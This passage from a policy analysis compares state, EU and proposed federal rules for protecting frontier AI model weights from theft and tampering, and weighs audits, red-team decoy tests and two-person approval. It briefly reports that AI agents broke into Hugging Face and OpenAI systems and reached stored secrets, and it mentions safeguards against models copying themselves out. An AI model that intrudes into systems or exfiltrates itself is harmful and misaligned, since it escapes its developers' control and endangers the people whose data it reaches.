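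Outsiders may not be able to tell how specific the security plan is, because the company can redact details to protect its cybersecurity. The company must explain the type of redaction and keep the full version for five years. The exception is sensible, since a full description of the defences would help attackers, but it means that someone other than the public has to check the plan. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, only that the framework describe how the company uses outside assessors.

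The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of underinvestment, the developer gained $30 million a year by skipping a safeguard. A $1 million fine for breaking a promise to install it would reduce that gain to $29 million. The Attorney General might find several violations, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but the fine alone is a weak incentive. The fine also doesn't apply if the developer never promised the safeguard.

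SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation, but unlike the False Claims Act, it doesn't give whistleblowers a share of any money recovered. It also bans materially false statements about whether the company follows its framework, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law is hard to update. A state department must recommend changes each year to the definitions of the models and companies the law covers, but the department can't set security standards. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants a federal law that lets agencies set binding standards, including minimum safety measures. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws shows the advantage of giving agencies such power, since CISA can add flaws without waiting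 for a new law.

### New York drops "reasonable" and Illinois adds an audit

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set a standard for the security itself by requiring a safety protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had criticised the bill for lacking "adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it into line with California's law. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI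 Models*.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause on weights as California's. It requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", which should make vague plans somewhat riskier. But although the new version is more specific about the document, it requires less of the security itself, because a company can comply by following a poor plan. Under the old wording, the state could have argued that guarding a dangerous model with only a password was unreasonable, even if the company's protocol called for exactly that.

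Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the original for giving the state recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. But Dempsey's criticism of "reasonable" applies here, because an inspector can't measure reasonableness. Before a theft, the old wording would have been useful mainly against companies with obviously poor security.

New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers must pay its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. The office can write rules to implement the act, which specifically lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The act does not mention a power to require particular safeguards, so a rule requiring developers to use hardware keys could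 face a legal challenge.

Illinois went further by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to publish a framework and have it audited start a year later.

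The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version from before final passage, requires developers to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor can read the unredacted framework and other necessary material, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may limit note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

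An auditor could therefore discover that a company had promised two-person approval and never introduced it. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether two-person approval is enough, or test the company's security by trying to steal the weights. The bill requires the auditor to have access to people with "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". Someone who tests whether models give dangerous answers could meet that description without knowing how to break into a data centre.

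The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as online shops do with the companies that scan them. The Illinois bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. These protections are useful, but the bill doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models in those states as well as nationwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on regulation that focuses on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. If so, that consensus favors the form of rule that FISMA applied to federal agencies, but without FISMA's minimum controls.

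### Thefts that developers don't have to report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Stealing or altering a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and the developer noticed the next day, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause.

That might not change even if the thief used the model to do $900 million of damage. A separate clause covers catastrophic harm, but only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Other laws might still require the company to disclose the theft, for example to its investors.

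California's whistleblower section has a broader definition that includes thefts leading to lost property. That definition determines which employees are protected, but doesn't extend the company's duty to report.

New York and Illinois generally require developers to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days from discovery. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

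The narrow definition is a serious gap because regulators need to know about thefts to learn which safeguards failed. The states could require developers to report every confirmed theft confidentially without the risk of alerting other attackers to a weakness, because the laws already exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The EU's code already treats the theft of weights as a serious incident and gives developers five days to report it.

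### Europe: name the attacker, then use the list or an equivalent

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a more detailed way to meet this general duty. Signing the code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The EU's powers to request information, get access to models or order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

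The security part of the code works in four steps:

1. The company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as "other expected threat actors". The company has to consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later.
2. It puts in place the safeguards listed in an appendix. It can replace many of them if the alternative achieves the same objective.
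3. It checks its defences, for example by hiring people to attack them.
4. It reports to the EU's AI Office on how the safeguards meet the goal, and justifies any replacement.

The appendix pairs each objective with a method. For example, a company must be able to account for every copy of the weights, and the method is to keep a secure register of where they are. If the company had hardware that prevented anyone from storing the weights outside one building, it could argue that this met the same objective. Other entries include encryption, background checks, limits on how much data leaves through an interface, and isolated test environments to stop a model from copying itself out.

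This design uses a regulator's expertise well. The AI Office can start with the code's common list and concentrate on the replacements, whereas officials enforcing TSA's pipeline rules have to judge each company's whole patching method. The code also directs companies to explain how far they follow relevant guidance, and cites RAND's weight-security report as an example. RAND's levels therefore have some regulatory influence, although their control lists are not law.

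The main weakness is that the company chooses which attackers to defend against. The attackers named as a minimum resemble those that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. They don't include state attackers, although the AI Office could argue that a leading developer should expect them. This choice can matter a lot, as in Anthropic's August risk report, which put some state attacks out of scope.

Some of the safeguards are also loosely worded. The code requires multifactor authentication without specifying that it must resist phishing, the same gap as in the 2021 executive order. It lists "zero trust architecture" without specifying what counts as a complete one. It requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", which is understandable because the technology wasn't ready in 2024. It calls for outside security reviews when a company's own expertise is inadequate, but a company may misjudge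 its own expertise.

The code exempts a model from its security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could get the better model for free, but it makes less sense for tampering, because an intruder could still alter the weaker model and harm its users.

The timing of the reports leaves another gap. A company must protect its models throughout their lives, but it must send the AI Office a report on a model only when it puts that model on the market. It might use a powerful model internally for months before then, or never release it at all.

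The table compares the code with the three state laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of rule | Management-based | Management-based | Management-based, with an audit | Hybrid |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories with the most capable models |
| Duty to protect weights | Publish a plan and follow it | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California | Name attackers, then use the listed safeguards or equivalents |
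| Who checks | Attorney General, with no required audit | State office and Attorney General | Yearly outside auditor, state agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office |
| Largest fine for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 | Optional way to meet a binding duty |

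The EU's fines could remove a developer's financial incentive to skip the safeguard. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, and even a 10% chance of paying it would cancel out the $30 million gain. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and they would first have to show that the company's security was inadequate.

### Federal measures that apply only in part

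The US government has mostly relied on export controls, government purchasing and voluntary agreements to secure frontier AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It also set security conditions for storing such weights abroad. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

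Even if the rule had survived, it would mainly have controlled where a company chose to send its weights. A developer that kept all its weights in the United States could have complied while leaving them poorly protected against foreign spies.

Congress has instead approached AI security through military purchasing. The defence authorisation act for 2026 included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. One section requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering. The framework could lead to detailed requirements, but a developer could avoid them by giving up defence work.

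Executive Order 14409's framework for frontier developers is voluntary, and NIST's planned overlays for AI are not binding by themselves. Congress or an agency could make an overlay mandatory by citing it in a law or contract. NIST could then revise the details without new legislation, although it might be slow, since seven years passed between editions of its main catalogue.

### The bills in Congress

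The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, followed the states' approach. ArcaMax reports that the draft would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. It would also have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, replied that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces.

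On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, only seven weeks after the discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that her version would not override stronger state laws but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, an auditor could, as in Illinois, check whether a company kept its own promises but not decide whether those promises were good enough.

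Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 but have not yet released the bill's text. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger protections. According to Transformer, the government would also place evaluators inside AI companies, and most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

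Evaluators who work inside a company could notice poor security that a yearly audit would miss. The government's emergency power to order a developer to switch off a model is less useful against theft, because a thief who already has a copy could keep running it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer. If approval depended on security, the government could have strong leverage over how developers protect their models. But a developer may hold the weights for months before it seeks approval. To cover the period when the most advanced models are still internal, a security condition would have to take effect at the start of training, or at least as soon as the model could be dangerous.

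OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for regulation, saying governments should require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. A general duty like this is easy for a company to support because the cost depends on how regulators interpret it. The proposal does include hosting companies, which may hold copies of a developer's weights. The state laws place duties on developers, so they reach a separate hosting company only through the developer's plan and contracts.

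### Safeguards that depend on the danger

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, comes closer to a prescriptive mandate than any of these bills. Under its proposal, NIST would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI models and set the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

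| Proposal | Form of rule | Who would check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Management-based, with audits | Independent auditors | Introduced in July and since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Management-based, with emergency powers | Government evaluators inside companies | Outline published |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Federal regulator | Proposed |
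| Hazard-level framework | Prescriptive, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models | Independent examiners inside companies | Policy paper |

The paper compares its scale with the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and with the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The state laws let developers decide how much protection their models need, a choice that laboratories don't have with viruses. The proposal would take that decision away from developers, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of those laws.

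Hazard levels would also identify which models need strong protection, which RAND's levels don't do, so a regulator could use the two scales together. For example, the hazard scale might put a model that could help someone build a biological weapon at the top level, and the rule might then require protection against standard operations by leading states, as at SL4. The agencies would still have to decide which attacker the rule should cover and whether the cost was justified.

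The agencies would also have little time, because the paper calls for them to publish the levels and an implementation plan within six months. They could probably set basic safeguards that quickly, but the higher levels, on which RAND's experts disagreed, would be much harder. A rushed list could require the wrong controls. The paper's plan to test the levels against real incidents would be only a partial check, because there are no known thefts from frontier developers to test them against.

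Another strength of the proposal is that examiners would work inside the companies, as federal officials do at large banks and nuclear power plants. The paper also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. Examiners who are there every day could see whether staff follow the rules between audits. But the government would need to find people who understand both AI and the methods of foreign intelligence services.

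The comparison with biosafety is weakest on timing. A laboratory usually knows which virus it is about to receive and can prepare the right room. A developer may not know how dangerous a model is until after training and testing it, and by then the weights exist. A rule based on hazard levels would therefore have to use the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities and require the safeguards before training starts.

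## Applying the record to AI developers

Congress could copy one of the federal mandates into a rule for AI developers, but frontier developers differ from government departments in ways that affect how well the rule would work. Some obstacles that slowed agencies are smaller at an AI company, while problems that most agencies hardly faced are much larger.

### What is easier at an AI company

The biggest advantage is that only a handful of companies train frontier models. Mitch and colleagues point out that some security regimes cover thousands of organisations, and the federal health privacy rules cover more than a million. The nuclear regulator spends 15,000 hours a year on security inspections. Divided among five developers, that would be about 3,000 hours each, ten times what a nuclear plant gets.

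Developers can also fund security faster. Agencies had to wait for Congress to approve their budgets, whereas a leading AI company can buy hardware keys with its own money. A regulator could also threaten a company more credibly than an agency, because a law could let the regulator fine a developer or stop it from training its next model, whereas nobody can close the State Department for keeping poor logs.

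OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies, so they should have fewer of the decades-old systems that made login cards hard to adopt. But new systems can also be complex. According to Nevo, a leading AI developer can have billions of lines of code to secure.

A developer's model weights matter more than its other assets. Agencies struggled to list all their devices, but a developer can start by listing every copy of its weights and the systems that give access to them. That list may still be long if the developer serves its model from many data centres.

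### What is harder

The best evidence for phishing-resistant logins and fast patching concerns criminals and bulk attacks, but a rule for model weights may have to protect against a foreign intelligence service. Nevo says no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states. Unlike an agency that missed its deadline for multifactor authentication, a developer ordered to reach SL5 could not buy a working product.

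Security could also slow the work itself. Using a hardware key takes a few seconds, but restricting access to weights could interrupt researchers who train and examine models all day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research and standards, calls for protection during training that does not reduce researchers' productivity. Staff vetting could also slow the work. Mitch and colleagues note that only US citizens can get a security clearance, while AI research relies heavily on people born abroad.

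The threat changes quickly as well. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. A rule written only for spies and dishonest employees might not have covered this intrusion.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), which examines how specific AI regulation should be, says that companies, not regulators, have most of the expertise on frontier models. It makes a partial exception for security, because national security agencies know a great deal about how states attack. The SL5 draft supports this exception, since Thiergart and colleagues were able to draw on existing government standards for shielded rooms, encryption equipment and buildings that hold secrets.

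That knowledge covers less of what is new about AI. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's second, third and fourth security levels with five existing sets of standards. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how people and software use a model's weights and building four independent layers of defence.

The federal record is therefore a good guide to ordinary safeguards, which developers need too, but a poor guide to isolated data centres and other defences that agencies have not had to build for AI.

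### Why a clean record proves little

An outcome standard might require a developer to keep the chance of its model weights being stolen below 1% a year. A regulator could not enforce this by counting thefts, because there would be too few to estimate a developer's risk.

Suppose five developers operate for four years and nobody learns of a theft. Together they have 20 "developer-years" without one. If each developer has the same chance, p, of a theft in any year, the chance of a clean record over n developer-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common statistical test finds the highest p at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

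(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 20 developer-years it gives 3/20, or 15% a year, compared with an exact answer of 13.9%. The true chance could be far lower, but the clean record can't rule out a rate near 15%. At that rate, the five companies would average three thefts in four years.

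If developers notice only half of all thefts, the limit doubles to about 30%. Even if they noticed every theft, a regulator would need 300 developer-years without one to show that the rate was below 1%, which would take five companies 60 years.

The formula assumes that every company faces the same risk every year and that thefts are independent, but neither assumption is likely to hold. A flaw in software that all five companies use could expose them together, and better attack tools could make the last four years a poor guide to the next four. It is also unknown what share of thefts companies notice.

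Theft counts would also make it hard to tell whether a new rule had worked. If each of the five developers had a 10% yearly chance of theft, there would be a 12% chance of four years without a theft at any of them. If the rule halved the yearly risk to 5%, that chance would rise to 36%. Four years without a theft would therefore be weak evidence that the rule had helped, and one theft would not show that it had failed.

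### Testing with expert attackers

A regulator that wants evidence about results therefore has to hire people to attack the developer. Government teams have some advantages over commercial ones. Mitch and colleagues describe a CISA team that spent eight months testing one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two to three months. Some government teams can also use classified information to imitate particular states. To avoid putting the real weights at risk, testers could try to remove a decoy file of the same size.

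The test needs a clear pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for measurable limits on security. The company had promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and, eventually, for states. Testers could never show that the company had broken this promise, because it could say that a successful theft had been extremely difficult.

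Mitch and colleagues' own example has the opposite problem. It would require a developer to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing the weights without authorisation, stealing them or tampering with them. It allows no failures, so one successful attack in a test would put the developer in breach. A more usable standard would specify the testers' skills, tools and time. For example, it could require that a team with the abilities of a major criminal group, one employee's login and 60 days fail to remove more than 1% of the decoy.

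A failed attack is limited evidence of security. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises, and if all four attacks in a year failed, the upper limit on the chance of success per attack would still be 53% by the same formula. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers.) After five years and 20 failures, the limit would be 14%, but only for attacks like the ones the team had tried. The testers' report is often more useful than the score, because a team that fails one step short of the weights has still found a serious problem.

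Finding enough testers would be difficult. Government teams already have trouble keeping staff, and CISA's teams lost people in early 2025. Companies may also fear that testers will expose trade secrets or report weaknesses to regulators. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. These exercises are a good way to find flaws and build trust, but they don't work well for enforcing a standard because the defenders know about the attacks in advance.

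### One safeguard, four rules

Two-person approval, under which nobody can access the model weights without a second person's agreement, shows how much the wording of a rule matters. It is a realistic candidate for a mandate. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) says Anthropic's security practices already require more than one person to authorise access to the systems where it develops and deploys frontier models.

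| Form | Possible wording | How an inspector would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive mandate | Two authorised employees must approve every request to read, copy or change the weights, each with their own hardware key | Compare access logs with approvals, and try to get in with one key |
| Outcome standard | One employee, or an outsider using one employee's account, must be unable to remove more than 1% of the weights | Give testers one employee's login and a decoy to steal |
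| Management-based rule | The company must assess the risk from insiders, choose suitable access controls and review them every year | Read the assessment and confirm that staff follow the plan |
| Hybrid rule | The company must use two-person approval or show that another design protects the weights equally well, and must pass the decoy test either way | Check the logs or the alternative design, then run the test |

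A company could obey the prescriptive mandate and still gain little from it. One person might hold both keys, or the second person might approve requests without reading them. If approvers examine only one request in ten, they will catch about a tenth of the bad ones. Thieves could also find an old backup that never went through the approval system. The regulator would have to amend the rule when a better safeguard became available. If new hardware never released the weights to anyone, for example, staff might have to keep approving requests that no longer served a purpose.

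Under the outcome standard, a company could prepare for the test or give the testers an account with unusually little access. To prevent this, the regulator should choose the account and keep the test date secret. The standard's wording could stay the same for years, but the testers would have to keep learning new methods.

The management-based rule is the easiest to evade, because the company can decide that its staff are trustworthy and then do very little. It is also the easiest to update, because the company can improve its plan as soon as it learns of a new threat, though it can weaken the plan just as quickly.

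A company might get around the hybrid by proposing a complicated alternative that the regulator doesn't understand. The decoy test limits this risk because the alternative still has to work against the testers. The regulator can also change the default safeguard and make the test harder independently of each other.

The hybrid looks best for this safeguard. Inspectors can read access logs easily and often, and the test can reveal a route to the weights that the logs don't cover. *From Principles to Rules* also favours a middle course for security requirements. It says that controls depend heavily on how a company implements them and that many AI-specific defences are unproven, but that experts can already write fairly specific guidance.

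### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues go beyond single rules and design whole systems for overseeing AI security. They studied US regimes in industries such as nuclear power, health care and card payments (seven according to their text, eight according to their table). They also reviewed earlier research and, between January and March 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

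The study rates four options.

| Option | Who takes part | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that join a consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
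| Voluntary cooperation | Companies that choose to work with the government | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about how the options would probably work, because the study couldn't establish which existing regimes produce the best security. A "high" rating therefore means that a regulator could set demanding rules and enforce them, not that similar regimes have had fewer break-ins.

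The first option would need a new law and a regulator in the Commerce Department. All developers would have to meet a basic list of controls. Developers that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, the threshold in the state laws, would also have to meet outcome standards, submit a security plan for approval and undergo government attack tests. A company with a critical weakness might get 30 days to fix it.

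The study's suggested penalties could change a developer's incentives. In the earlier example, skipping a safeguard saved the company $30 million a year. The study suggests fines for the worst violations that start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day, which would cancel that saving in four days. It also suggests capping fines at perhaps 2% of yearly revenue, or $200 million for a company that takes in $10 billion.

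The second option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. The plan's highest tier, for models that handle secret data, would require the equivalent of SL5. No developer could meet that today, so the government would have to lower the requirement or go without the models. The plan would also build on OMB's 2022 memorandum on software attestations, which OMB has since withdrawn.

In the third option, companies would form a consortium, write the standards themselves and hire outside auditors. The companies know which controls work and what they cost, so they might choose a cheaper set that works just as well. But the consortium could punish a company only by expelling it or publicising its failures, and strict rules would discourage companies from joining.

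The fourth option covers shared standards, intelligence about attackers, attack tests and help vetting staff. One person from the industry told the researchers that the government shares too much technical data companies can get themselves, and not enough analysis to guide executives' decisions. The government could improve this support under any of the other options, so it doesn't have to choose between helping developers and regulating them.

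### What a law could require

A law could require a security level, such as SL3 or SL4. This would focus attention on the attacker and let the company choose its own defences. But RAND's levels have no pass-or-fail test, and *AI Security Priorities* says standards are still needed to explain which technical controls, access policies and monitoring each level requires.

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST write voluntary standards with three levels based on the attacker's abilities. They would cover secret changes to a model as well as theft. Companies could find mistakes in a voluntary standard before it became law, but those with the weakest security might ignore it.

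A requirement for SL5 would have to wait until the technology exists. The small prototype data centre in Nevo's plan would run models but not train them. In an emergency, a developer could move a model there if it was found to be dangerous only after training. That would help with one of the main weaknesses of hazard-based rules, though the weights would still need protection until the move.

A fixed list of controls is the quickest design to write and enforce. Agencies made their clearest progress when OMB or CISA specified a safeguard and a date, and a developer can install most of the same safeguards now. A chief information security officer told Healey that security chiefs want specific rules, even if their companies may not. If regulators or prosecutors question their work after a break-in, security chiefs can show that they followed the rules. A list is much weaker against a state,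 which can look for whatever the list leaves out.

A regulator could also approve each company's security plan and then inspect the company. This would be a large improvement on the state laws, which don't require anyone to decide whether a plan is good enough. It is also more practical for five developers than for thousands of hospitals. Like other management-based rules, it would depend on the regulator's expertise.

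*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gradual approach. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their model weights, and the requirements would become stricter and more detailed as models became more capable. This would give the regulator time to learn about developers' defences before it had to judge them, but developers could keep poor defences in the meantime.

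The strongest case is for combining a minimum list of required safeguards with attack tests. The list makes companies adopt well-understood protections, and the tests can find the gaps between them. Developers could begin with the list while the government recruits testers. The first failed test should lead to repairs and another test rather than a fine, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to steer testers away from its weak points. Fines make more sense when a company fails to fix what the testers found.

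This design would not guarantee protection against the most capable states, because testers might miss a weakness that a foreign agency knows about. It would still give a regulator much better information than a plan or a signed statement.

### Would the benefits justify the cost?

Suppose a mandate costs each developer $200 million a year, including the cost of delayed research. In the earlier example, a theft did $12 billion of damage in total. The mandate would be worth its cost if it lowered each developer's yearly chance of theft by at least 1.7 percentage points ($200 million ÷ $12 billion).

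Nobody could detect such a small change by counting thefts, so legislators would have to rely on attack tests, evidence from other industries and expert judgement, all of which could be wrong. This uncertainty is a better reason to begin with cheap safeguards that have worked elsewhere than to do nothing, because the damage from a theft is just as uncertain and could be far greater than $12 billion.

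### Smaller companies

Security rules often burden small firms the most. Small health care providers had trouble completing the required risk assessments. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the rules for defence contractors as a serious barrier.

A threshold can prevent most of this, because a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations can also afford a security team. But the government-enforced option in the study also covers much smaller models. Its middle tier starts at 10²³ calculations, a thousandth of the frontier threshold, and even developers below that would have to register their models and meet the basic controls. That would burden many companies whose models a thief has little reason to steal. Leaving out the bottom tier, and probably much of the middle one, would make the rule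 easier to defend.

The threshold would need regular review. *From Principles to Rules* notes that computing power is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, which are themselves a rough guide to its risk. A small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model should not escape the rule for long.

### Competition with China

If American developers have to follow strict rules and Chinese developers don't, the rules could help China catch up. The usual reply is that a theft from an American developer could help China more. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on how much the rules slow research and how many thefts they prevent.

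A developer might have a six-month lead that a theft would erase. If access limits slowed its research by 5%, it would lose about 18 days a year, a tenth of its lead. The limits would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points to make up for that. If they slowed research by only 1%, a cut of two points would be enough.

This example probably overstates how much the developer would lose from a theft. The thief would get today's model but not necessarily the skills or computers to build the next one, and Chinese companies can already copy some abilities through distillation. The example also leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which is a reason for security even if the lead doesn't matter. The objection is therefore strong against rules that interfere with daily research, but weak against rules requiring phishing-resistant logins and prompt patching, which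 should barely slow anyone down.

### Standards that go out of date

A detailed rule could lock in today's ideas about AI security, and the government is often slow to revise its standards. NIST has tried to work faster by publishing rough "zero drafts" of AI standards for others to improve. Mitch and colleagues warn that an early draft may leave out important views or settle on a method before anyone knows whether it works best.

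Congress can reduce the problem by setting the goal, the penalties and the regulator's powers in law and leaving the list of controls to the regulator, much as CISA maintains its own catalogue of exploited flaws. The law could also make each control expire after two years unless the regulator renews it. This would force a review, but a useful safeguard could lapse if the regulator were short of staff or companies lobbied against renewal.

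Attack tests are easier to keep current, since testers can try a new method as soon as they learn it. The regulator would have to tell companies when it made the tests harder and give them time to respond. A developer may need years to get a new security feature built into its chips, but it can close an unnecessary account the same day.
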